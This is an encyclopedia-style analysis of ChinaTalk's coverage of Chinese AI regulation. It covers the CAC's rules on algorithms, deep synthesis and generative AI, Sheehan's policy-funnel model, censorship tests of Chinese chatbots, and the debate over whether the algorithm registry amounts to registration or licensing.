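# ChinaTalk's coverage of Chinese AI regulation and industrial policy

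## ChinaTalk and how China makes its AI rules

ChinaTalk is a podcast and newsletter about China, technology and US–China relations, founded by Jordan Schneider, its editor-in-chief. Since 2022 it has covered how the Chinese government regulates artificial intelligence (AI), through rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, and how the government promotes it, most recently through a national plan to spread AI across the economy. ChinaTalk tells advertisers that its audience includes White House staff, congressional aides and over a thousand journalists, which suggests why its reading of Chinese rules matters outside China.

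Before ChinaTalk, Schneider worked at the short-video company Kwai, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the consultancy Eurasia Group. He holds a master's degree in economics from Peking University. He and his staff call ChinaTalk a "hybrid think tank and media outlet". They publish interviews on Chinese AI policy, usually as a podcast episode followed by an edited transcript. They also publish translations of Chinese documents, staff analysis, and reports by guest writers, some of whom use pseudonyms. Schneider mostly asks the questions, so the judgements in ChinaTalk are often other people's. Subscriptions, advertising and grants fund ChinaTalk, and past funders include Anthropic, an American AI developer that competes with Chinese ones. ChinaTalk also covers many subjects besides Chinese regulation. In November 2026, for example, Schneider ran an emergency episode on a 132-page American export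 control rule.

### The regulator and its three regulations

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, writes and enforces most of its AI rules. The CAC was created in 2014 and mainly controls online content, though it has since taken on cybersecurity and data policy. It is part of the Communist Party's bureaucracy and has a second identity within the government. The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, sits above the ministries. It issued the 2017 national AI development plan but took no direct part in the three regulations that follow.

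| Regulation | Draft | Issued | In effect | Issuing bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm rules | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | CAC and three others |
| Deep synthesis rules | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC and two others |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | CAC and six others |

The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms (*互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定*) apply to systems that choose, rank or schedule what people see. They give users the right to turn off such recommendations and require platforms to intervene manually to keep lists of "hot topics" in line with official values. Providers whose services have "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase officials interpret broadly, must also file details with a new algorithm registry.

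The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC)'s deep synthesis rules, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), cover text, images, audio and video that AI has made or altered. Providers must label material that could mislead the public, check users' real names and keep "fake news" off their services. The CAC and its partners signed the rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The deep synthesis rules already covered chatbots on paper, but the CAC thought them inadequate because they were designed with deepfakes in mind, and it released a new draft within five months. The resulting Interim Measures govern generative AI services offered to the public in China. Providers have duties over training data, and their models' output must uphold "core socialist values", the official list of political and moral values. The final text was much milder than the April draft.

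### Matt Sheehan on ChinaTalk

In 2023 Schneider twice had Matt Sheehan on as a guest to explain these rules. Sheehan is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. According to his online biography, *About Matt*, he lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a correspondent.

Sheehan first appeared on ChinaTalk with Hadrien Pouget, a Carnegie colleague who studied the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft. The episode, *AI's Regulatory Future in the US, China, and EU* (2023), came out on 20 February, and Schneider and his colleague Nicholas Welch published the transcript in two parts in March. Part one, Welch and Schneider (2023), *AI's Regulatory Future*, is mostly about scientific collaboration. In it, Sheehan argued that ending joint research with China would not keep American results from China, since AI researchers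 post their papers online for anyone to copy.

Part two, Welch and Schneider (2023), *TikTok Live Show + AI's Regulatory Future*, compares regulators. Pouget described a European law that sorts AI applications by risk, sets broad requirements for each class and leaves the details to technical standards. He doubted that anyone could write those standards well, because nobody can yet say with confidence how a neural network will behave. Sheehan called the European approach "horizontal" because one law covers everything, and the Chinese approach "vertical" because officials regulate one application that worries them, then move on to the next. The United States had nothing comparable, and Sheehan thought Americans would get to watch the two experiments side by side.

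Schneider guessed that the most stressed people in the business were Chinese engineers building language models. A competitor could coax a rival's model into insulting the Party and post the result online, and even a model that never discussed politics might get into trouble for preferring American films. Sheehan agreed that avoiding such problems would be hard, and said he would not be surprised if Baidu, the search company, had to delay the chatbot it had promised for March. Baidu released Ernie Bot that month, but only to invited users.

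Two years later, Sheehan thought regulators had less to worry about. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and Scott Singer suggested that a chatbot's slip matters less to the Party than a viral post, since only one user sees the chatbot's answer. Schneider's scenario is an exception, because a screenshot makes the answer public.

Sheehan returned on 29 August 2023 for a 56-minute episode, which Metacast lists as *How China Regulates AI* (2023). In the episode description, ChinaTalk asked how the public, companies, academics and civil society influence important Chinese regulations, and linked to a paper Sheehan had published in July. He answers the question in that paper and its sequel.

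### The policy funnel

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) proposed reading the texts of Chinese regulations and tracing each term and clause to its origin through earlier drafts, state media, scholarship and company reports. From this work he developed a four-layer model, which he calls the policy funnel. He was responding to some analysts abroad who dismissed the regulations as meaningless because Xi Jinping can ignore them, and to some American politicians who cited them only as a reason to move faster at home.

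A rule begins when a change in the real world, such as a new capability, a new business model or a scandal, creates a problem. The state of the economy also matters, because it limits how much a rule may cost. Party ideology, including Xi's stated priorities, then determines whether officials see the change as a problem, and what kind. In the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over remedies. Finally, the Party and state bureaucracies turn some of those remedies into binding text, while competing over who gets to write it. Sheehan says that in practice proposals "pinball" between these layers, in an order that varies with the issue.

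Sheehan (2024) describes a fairly regular drafting process in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. One of the CAC's dozen or so bureaus produces a draft, sometimes written by outside experts, more than a hundred of whom can be involved in a single regulation. The bureau circulates the draft within the CAC and then to other ministries. After public comment, the CAC revises it, sends it to the ministries again and issues the final version, often with co-signatories.

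Agencies that co-sign rules help enforce them, and they may want something in return. The final version of the recommendation algorithm rules added a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition. Sheehan thinks the antitrust regulator, which signed only the final version, was responsible for the ban. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), an English translation of the rules, lists "more bureaucracies at the table" first among the changes.

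Xi plays a surprisingly small part in this process. In Sheehan's view, he sets a direction and nobody will write a rule that contradicts him, but he had not personally managed AI regulation as he managed the Zero COVID lockdowns. Sheehan bases this partly on what is missing: state media had not credited Xi with directing these rules, and the texts are less uncompromising than policies he took over himself. Such absences are limited evidence, because the process mostly happens out of public view. Sheehan's funnel model is more convincing where he can trace a particular provision to particular outsiders.

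Sheehan traces most of the history of the term "deep synthesis". In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee asked for rules on deepfakes. Some months earlier the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, had published a report calling "deepfake" an unscientific label and proposing "deep synthesis" instead, a phrase that had never appeared in state media. The CAC's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's phrase. Sheehan could not establish how it got into the draft. He suspects Tencent's campaign partly backfired, because the company had advertised many harmless uses of the technology, including AI-written text, and the regulators brought those under the rules as well.

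### How delivery workers got into the rules

The recommendation algorithm rules grew out of a dispute over news, because the Party wanted to keep its say over which stories people see. ByteDance, which later created TikTok, built the news app Toutiao to show each reader what they liked, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. ByteDance's founder told a business magazine that Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and promoted no particular values. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, rebuked him within weeks, and in April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

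Yet Article 20 of the finished rules covers labour. It requires platforms that use algorithms to dispatch workers to protect those workers' right to pay and rest, and to improve the systems that assign orders and set wages and hours. Sheehan's account of how this clause came about is the best worked example of the funnel.

The real-world problem was food delivery. In 2020 the industry had some six million scooter couriers, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, held about 98 percent of the market. Their algorithms assigned the orders, chose the routes and set the deadlines, and competition kept shortening the deadlines. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu*, which belongs to a state-owned publisher, ran a long investigation based on dozens of interviews. Couriers described running red lights to avoid fines for lateness and following routes that led against traffic or through walls. The left-wing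 journal Chuang (2020) published an English translation, with a summary noting that the algorithms' creators had celebrated ever-shorter delivery times as a triumph of technology.

*Renwu*'s reporters drew heavily on sociologists such as Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had studied couriers for years, and their article brought this research to a mass audience. It had over three million views on the social network Weibo alone within a month, according to *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022). Meituan gave its riders eight minutes of flexible time. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer, and critics complained that it had passed the problem on to customers.

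Politics helped the article, because in late 2020 the leadership was turning against the large technology platforms. It soon halted the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant and fined Meituan about $530 million. Sheehan and Du suspect that the article might have been too inflammatory to publish a few years earlier, when the government was still championing these companies.

The bureaucracy moved the following summer. On 7 July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms. Later that month seven agencies, with the CAC among the leaders, told platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set deadlines and to adopt a "moderate" one. In August the CAC put a clause on workers into its draft recommendation rules. (Sheehan at one point lists Article 20 among the additions made after the draft, but his own timeline and his earlier article with Du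 both place the clause in the draft.)

Sheehan's evidence goes beyond the timing. Unnamed advisers who worked on the regulation told him that the *Renwu* article and the outcry over it were the reason for the clause. By August the CAC also had a State Council statement to follow, so the article may not have influenced the drafters directly. Still, it seems very unlikely that the clause would exist without the article.

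Couriers who tried to press their own case fared worse. Police detained strike leaders and, in early 2021, arrested a prominent labour organiser. It is also unclear how much the clause helped couriers still working. Meituan said in its registry filing that it calculates four delivery times and shows the longest, and an engineering manager at one of the two companies told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Both accounts come from the companies' side. Sheehan did not measure working conditions, and the anecdotes he had heard suggested that the job was still gruelling.

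The authorities returned to the matter in April 2026, when the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council issued new guidelines on gig work, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026). Under the guidelines, platforms should consult unions and worker representatives on pay and estimated task times, and give workers a say in the rules that algorithms apply to them.

Concern about AI and work has spread well beyond couriers. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking about a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists to rank seven risks, once in early 2024 and again in early 2026. The effect on jobs rose from sixth place to second, almost level with misinformation. The sample was small, and Sheehan calls the surveys "very unscientific". But the participants advise government and companies, and under the funnel model, an analyst would look there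 for signs of the next rule.

### Four eras

The funnel explains how a clause gets into a regulation, but it is less useful for explaining why Beijing tightens control in some years and loosens it in others. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that leaders use AI to drive growth when they feel technologically behind and return to asserting control when they feel strong. They divide the record since 2017 into four periods.

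In the "Go-Go Era", from 2017 to early 2020, the Ministry of Science and Technology led, money poured in, and regulation was light. Chinese startups took 48 percent of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, up from 11 percent a year earlier. In the "Crackdown Era", which lasted until late 2022, Chinese firms dominated facial recognition, officials believed they had largely caught up with the United States, and the CAC wrote its first two AI regulations.

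ChatGPT ended that confidence and opened the "Catch-Up Era". Growth in 2022 was only about 3 percent, American chip controls looked threatening, and the government softened its generative AI rules. The economic planning ministry signed the rules second, after the CAC, and in China the order of signatures indicates rank. China also put off the comprehensive AI law that Sheehan had expected in his 2023 paper. The "Crossroads Era" began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones.

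This is a useful description, but as a law of Chinese politics it rests on only three turning points, and some of the evidence fits it loosely. Singer and Sheehan say technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, yet by their own figures the economy grew steadily at about 6.5 percent in the Go-Go years, when they think China felt behind. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth fell to 2.3 percent. The CAC also blocked Toutiao for three weeks in the middle of the supposedly permissive period.

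For the current era, Singer and Sheehan's two factors pointed in opposite directions. DeepSeek had restored the leadership's confidence, but the economy was still weak, and venture investment in Chinese AI startups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025. They saw early signs of tighter control, including new labelling duties and reported travel restrictions on DeepSeek staff, but made no firm forecast. They named the agency in charge for each earlier era and wrote "TBD" for the current one.

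## The 2023 generative AI rules and whether they would hold China back

Nicholas Welch and Jordan Schneider's *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* appeared in Foreign Policy on 3 March 2023, more than five weeks before the CAC published its draft rules on generative AI. Welch and Schneider argued that China's ambition to lead in AI would soon conflict with its censorship. In their view, the Party puts control of information ahead of innovation, which could slow the development and release of language models and leave China "a pace behind the West". They argued that Xi would have to choose between keeping up with the technology and avoiding short-term unrest.

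Schneider's newsletter of the same day, *ChatXiPT, Tweets of the Week, Three Body Problem, Trudeau Troubles* (2023), included his tweet naming the Party as the obstacle to Chinese leadership in AI. It also carried an essay by Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, an American research institute. He thought the need to make chatbots useful would limit propaganda, because people want them to edit their writing or plan a trip and will abandon one that puts ideology first.

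Welch and Schneider hedged their forecast and gave no date or measure for it. Other ChinaTalk writers made it more specific over the following year. Their pieces contain three distinct claims: censorship would make Chinese models weaker, compliance would cost small firms too much, and AI would spread more slowly through the Chinese economy.

### The April draft and the July text

Three days after the CAC published its draft, Irene Zhang (2023) asked ChinaTalk's readers in *China's New AI Regulations* whether anyone could enforce it. In the translation by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the draft required providers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Irene Zhang took this to mean that they would have to fact-check all of that data. Language models also generate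 false statements, so no provider could promise that the output would be true.

If a model produced forbidden content, the provider had three months to retrain it or otherwise prevent a repeat. Irene Zhang saw this as a grace period that would let the authorities avoid closing too many products. Users had to give their real identities. A provider that refused to correct its service risked suspension and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,500 to $15,000. Zhang thought the fines were mild and that criminal investigation was the more serious threat.

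She had doubts about enforcement because day-to-day censorship in China was, by her description, reactive, manual and sometimes haphazard. Censors had struggled with the volume of video shared during the November 2022 protests, and generative AI can produce endless new material. Many Chinese lawyers also seemed unconvinced that the draft was enforceable. Her subtitle quotes the suggestion to "just treat it as a beautiful vision for humanity".

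The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), finalized in July, differ from the draft on most of the points that had worried Irene Zhang.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that do not serve the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Truth of output | Output must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
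| Training data | Providers must ensure its truth and accuracy | Providers take effective measures to improve both |
| Forbidden output | Filter it and prevent a repeat within three months | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service | Warn, restrict, suspend or end service; keep records and report |
| Users' real names | Required | No clause |
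| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All services to the public | Services with public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities |
| Fines where other laws are silent | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None; warnings, correction orders or suspension |

Most of these changes replaced a requirement to guarantee a result with a requirement to make an effort. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, an analysis from that July, took the opposite view to Irene Zhang on the three-month deadline. It treated the deadline as a burden, especially for developers of open-source models, who would have had to keep retraining old versions. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, credit the public consultation with narrowing the rules' scope and reducing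 the obligations.

The July text was milder only in some respects. It kept the requirement on core socialist values and added a duty to report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities. Dropping the real-name clause probably changed little, because the deep synthesis rules already required providers to check users' real names.

### Two complaints about the final rules

Late in 2023 ChinaTalk published two pieces that still criticized the rules as too heavy. The first, *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms*, was by L-squared, a pseudonymous tech worker in Beijing who had spoken to people dealing with the regulator. An employee of a business software company told her that officials could count business employees as part of "the public", so the exemption for services that do not face the public was narrower than foreign reports suggested. Companies building tools only for their own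 staff did seem to be exempt.

She also found that 50 of the 151 deep synthesis algorithms companies had registered in the CAC's June and August lists served business customers, with uses such as voice synthesis and customer service. This shows that many business services were registering. It is weaker evidence about the July exemption, because the companies filed under the older deep synthesis rules and the June list came out before the Interim Measures existed.

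L-squared cited a news report that registration could take two to three months, with one employee contacting regulators almost three times a week. She thought this favoured companies with large compliance teams, and found that large firms made up 40 percent of the companies on the lists, more than any other size group. That is limited evidence for her view, because small firms and startups together made up 44.2 percent by the same count, and nobody knows how many small firms had tried to register or given up.

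Her account of a small company's choices is more persuasive. A firm that could not afford to train a model had to build on one that the CAC had approved. It could pay for a closed model or use a free one that performed worse. It could also fine-tune the free one, but then it had to explain the fine-tuning to regulators. Most firms would also have to buy a content filter from a giant such as Baidu or Tencent. The draft security standard of October 2023 would narrow these choices further by ruling out unregistered foreign models.

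Large firms had their own worries. The share price of iFlytek, a speech technology company, fell 10 percent after its study tablet called Mao Zedong "narrow-minded". But L-squared worried most about diffusion. She drew on the scholar Jeffrey Ding's work to argue that a country gains from a technology by adopting it widely, and that China was burdening even low-risk applications. She admitted that nobody could say how much of the gap between Chinese models and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, came from complying with the rules.

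In *AI in Chains*, Ciel Qi agreed with L-squared, arguing mostly from the legal texts. Qi expected content controls to weaken the models by narrowing their training data. The draft standard, for example, required providers to reject any dataset with more than five percent illegal or harmful information. Providers would also have to assess each service before launch and after every major update, and to test and certify the people who label their data. Qi also thought users might turn to foreign chatbots for fear of generating something illegal by accident, which would deprive Chinese developers of revenue and feedback.

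The last step is the weakest, because China blocks the leading Western chatbots and most users had no easy alternative. Qi also acknowledged that the slowdown was avoidable, because the measures were "interim" and the authorities might still soften the draft standard.

L-squared sounded less alarmed a few months later on *Inside China's AI Ecosystem*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She said the rules were demanding on paper but enforced much less strictly. Regulators had approved only about 40 services by then, and she believed that many more were operating without approval. Some companies described a product as an internal test and then let in everyone who applied. She expected officials to overlook training data from blocked sites such as Wikipedia because they did not want Chinese AI to fall too far behind. If she was right, many companies were avoiding the compliance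 burdens her earlier article described.

### The case that the rules help industry

In early 2024, Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, went further and argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the rules were good for Chinese AI companies. She wrote that the Interim Measures mostly repeat existing law and give the public little protection. In her view, their main effect is to show officials, courts and investors what the leadership wants.

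Angela Zhang's argument depends on how the rules changed between April and July. The CAC's April draft had suggested strict control, but the final text, negotiated with ministries responsible for growth and science, made it clear that the supporters of development had prevailed. This mattered because Chinese agencies and courts have wide discretion over enforcement and look to the leadership for cues. Investors also needed reassurance, since the crackdown of 2020 to 2022 had wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese technology companies. The measures also gave ministries, local governments and companies a common plan for sharing data and computing power. Zhang concluded that this leniency might give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk of accidents that stricter rules would have prevented.

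Angela Zhang and L-squared disagree about how widely the rules apply. Zhang says the exemption for services that do not face the public is large, and that only services able to influence public opinion need a licence. L-squared's contacts described officials who read both limits on the rules narrowly, and one law firm had found that a comment function could be enough to trigger the filing duty. Practitioners are the better source on how the rules worked in 2023, though L-squared relied on only a few.

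The signal is also hard to find in the investment record. Venture investment in Chinese AI startups was still falling steeply in early 2025, according to Singer and Sheehan's figures, although a weak economy could account for that. Angela Zhang herself noted that interim rules are a weak commitment. But her account does explain why a government with such strict rules would enforce them so loosely, which L-squared's and Qi's articles leave out.

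### What the chatbots would say

In early 2024, Nancy Yu tested Baichuan, DeepSeek, Yi and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen for ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. She gave each model seven statements from a questionnaire on Chinese political attitudes, such as that the government should not punish people for mocking national leaders, and asked it to agree or disagree based on the facts. She then asked open-ended questions about semiconductor policy, US–China relations and the rule of law, and asked for a speech about China for Donald Trump's first day in office in 2025.

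Yu tested the models with English and Chinese prompts. Where she could, she used both the version on Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models, and the version on the company's platform in China, where censorship is stricter. She tested Yi only on Hugging Face because its Chinese service was not yet widely available.

DeepSeek's answers followed the Party line most closely on both sites. Yi gave liberal answers and showed no sign of censorship. Qianwen's and Baichuan's answers varied with the site and the language, and were sometimes opposite when Yu repeated a question in a new window. Qianwen answered on Hugging Face that mocking leaders is a fundamental right, but on the Chinese platform that it depends on the type of government.

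The open-ended answers were better than the 2023 forecast would suggest. GPT-4 did best overall, but the answers from all four Chinese models criticised China's semiconductor policy and made the same main points as GPT-4's. Quality fell on the most sensitive question, about the rule of law, to which Qianwen's Chinese version gave a nonsensical answer that included the phrase "the rule of Frosty". The Trump speech fits this pattern less well, since Qianwen refused to write one on Hugging Face but wrote a lively one on the Chinese platform.

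Yu concluded that China had found a workable balance in which censorship made answers on political subjects worse but left the rest largely intact. She attributed the restrictions to both training that steers a model towards approved answers and a keyword filter on top of it. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026) suggests that companies need the filter because training alone is too unreliable to meet Chinese censorship requirements.

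Yu used too few prompts, and the answers were too unstable, to rank the models. In a much larger study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, usually in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the American models at most 2.8 percent. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, against 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

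Pan and Xu then considered whether Chinese training data or weaker technology could explain the difference. Switching to English should remove most of the difference if training data were the cause, but language had a much smaller effect than country of origin. Weaker technology should make Chinese models do badly on milder questions too, yet the gap shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model based on a version from before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least. Pan and Xu treat this as only suggestive, because ChatGLM's university origins might also explain it, and they do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

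This supports Yu's general finding but undermines her comparison of individual models. Baichuan, which often gave liberal answers in her test, refused more than any other model in the other study, though the versions and questions differed. Neither study measured coding, mathematics or science, so neither can show whether censorship weakens a model in general.

### The forecast after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, on 20 January 2025. It reported spending only a fraction of what its American rivals did, and Nvidia, the American chipmaker, soon suffered the largest one-day loss of value in stock market history. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* recalls that many people had expected Chinese models to lag well behind. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, had thought censorship made it unlikely that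 they would approach ChatGPT. ChinaTalk responded to what it called the "DeepSeek shock" within days with *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which translated a closed-door discussion among Chinese researchers and investors.

DeepSeek, the company behind this success, made the chatbot that Yu had found most censored a year earlier, and R1 was censored too. ChinaFile reports that researchers at the University of Southern California asked R1 more than 600 sensitive questions. It left fewer than 2 percent unanswered, but more than 11 percent of its answers did not match the question or the model's own reasoning.

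Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones since then. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with little supervision. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the American frontier. AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models.

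In July the startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Read literally, Welch and Schneider were right that China is a pace behind, but they blamed censorship, and the evidence for that is poor. Chinese models also lag in cybersecurity, which has little to do with political content. A rival explanation is American policy, including export controls on chips, which an interviewee of the Harvard Kennedy School said had slowed the leading Chinese labs. Censorship has clearly made Chinese models worse on Chinese politics. It may also make them worse on other topics, since Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly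 because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao. Chinese developers have still reached the top of the open-weight field.

China has kept adjusting the balance between control and innovation rather than making the choice Welch and Schneider expected Xi to face. In December 2025, Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* reported that officials were still weighing the two, after removing nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months.

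The claim about small firms is harder to judge because the ones that gave up do not appear in any CAC list. L-squared's account of the costs is credible, though many companies evidently bore them, since 238 services completed the filing process in 2024. Some young companies did very well. Z.ai, founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by mid-July. But Z.ai and DeepSeek, which had a hedge fund behind it, could afford lawyers and content filters. L-squared was worried about companies building modest products on other people's models.

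The claim about diffusion is the least tested of the three. In early 2024, L-squared cited estimates that ByteDance's chatbot, one of the most popular in China, had 17 million monthly users, while ChatGPT had 27 million in the United States, which has about a quarter of China's population. Those figures are consistent with slower adoption in China, but the Chinese products were also newer.

The best evidence of wide use comes from abroad. In the second half of 2025, three Chinese developers were consistently among the ten most used on OpenRouter, an international marketplace for models, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese open-weight models spreading around the world. Foreign businesses mostly want models to help with questions such as where an order is, so political censorship seldom affects them. Their choices are weak evidence for or against L-squared's claim, because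 a foreign company running a downloaded model never has to file with the CAC. Adoption figures from inside China will also be hard to interpret, because from August 2025 the AI+ Plan pushed companies and local governments to use AI while the rules stayed in force.

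## The algorithm registry: registration or licence

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must file it with the CAC, but two scholars disagreed about whether this amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Zhang wrote in early 2024 that many firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and no longer needed a licence before launch. She relied on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023. Sheehan wrote in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper that regulators were in practice running something closer to a licensing system, because they did not accept a registration until they were satisfied that the model was safe.

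In November 2024, ChinaTalk published *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, in which the pseudonymous Bit Wise tried to settle the matter. Bit Wise read official documents and Chinese legal commentary, and between April and June 2024 interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had taken AI companies through the process. Sheehan, a party to the dispute, commented on a draft. The sources sometimes contradicted each other, and often described the procedures as poorly formalized and constantly changing. Bit Wise concluded that China runs an ordinary registration that is mostly a formality alongside a separate large-model filing that works much like a licence.

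### The ten-day rule

The registry dates from March 2022, when the recommendation algorithm rules took effect. Article 24 requires providers of services with public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities to file within ten working days of launch. The provider submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. Article 27 adds a security assessment. Because the deadline falls after launch, Bit Wise infers that the drafters intended a simple registration.

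That would fit Chinese custom. People and companies register construction projects, published books and even the colour of a car, and the authorities normally ask only for basic facts. Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment paper traces the earliest public call for an algorithm registry to 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment found through a Baidu advertisement. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, argued that without a registry the public could not know whether Baidu had tampered with its search results for money. An expert the CAC consulted on the 2022 rules also pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

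The first thirty filings, which the CAC published in August 2022, contained very little. Weibo, for example, described its list of trending searches as the sum of three measures of popularity, multiplied by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found from the registry's user manual that companies also had to name their training data sets, state whether the algorithm took in biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. The public could not see any of this additional information. Companies apparently did not have to hand over any code.

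The deep synthesis rules repeated these duties and extended them to firms that supply the technology to others. Baidu therefore filed its Ernie model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for its business products. Article 17 of the Interim Measures then applied the same filing rules to generative AI services and again required a security assessment. On paper, chatbot providers in 2023 had much the same filing duties as video feed providers in 2022.

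### From registration to approval

In practice the chatbot faced a good deal more. Suppose a startup in Hangzhou has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to everyone. It first completes the ordinary registration. If it were selling only to businesses, the process might end there, though, as L-squared had heard, officials may treat some business products as public too. For a public chatbot, the authorities then ask for a large-model filing. (Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether a company can also start this step itself.)

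The startup submits five attachments: a security self-assessment, a service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, and the questions it uses to test the model. It also creates accounts so that the provincial CAC can try the chatbot before launch. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies. Sources disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded documents to Beijing. The CAC does not publish what the testers look for, but all the insiders Bit Wise talked to agreed that content would come first.

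If officials dislike the answers, the startup adjusts the model and they retest it until they are satisfied. The startup seems to stay in contact with the regulator after approval, much as social media platforms do. The latest notice on approvals, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), also requires the startup to show users the model's name and filing number.

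The three regulations do not mention this testing. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." In summer 2023 some lawyers called the testing "security assessment 2.0", because officials had temporarily fallen back on a 2018 procedure for new technologies that also involved the police. The CAC calls the large-model filing the filing of generative AI services, and publishes the approved models separately from the algorithm registry.

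Sheehan was right about public chatbots. Officials can examine a model before release and keep it offline until they are satisfied. Angela Zhang's description better fits the lighter procedures, which are ordinary registration and a route now open to companies whose apps run on someone else's approved model. These companies register their apps with the local CAC. The lawyers she cited may have seen an early form of that second route, but she applied their remark to AI firms in general.

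Later evidence also favours Sheehan. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a 2026 survey of Chinese AI law, describes filing as mandatory before launch. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those whose providers had not filed, and in June it opened a platform where the public can report violations. The campaign also implies that some services were still running without approval, as L-squared had believed two years earlier.

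### What the counts can show

In May 2024 the technology news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models, about 45 percent of them registered. By August the CAC had approved 190 models, and approvals have multiplied since then. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year. Subtracting the additions from the totals gives the figures for the end of 2024.

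| Date | Services approved through large-model filing | Apps on approved models, registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | No figure |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026 the CAC approved 497 services, more than in the whole of 2025.

These figures cannot show how strict the process is, because the CAC publishes only its approvals. The lists that L-squared studied also left out unsuccessful applicants. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, since it can always change the model and try again, and some companies may keep doing this for a long time. 36Kr's estimate does not show how many applicants were unsuccessful either, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 models and may never have meant to put them online.

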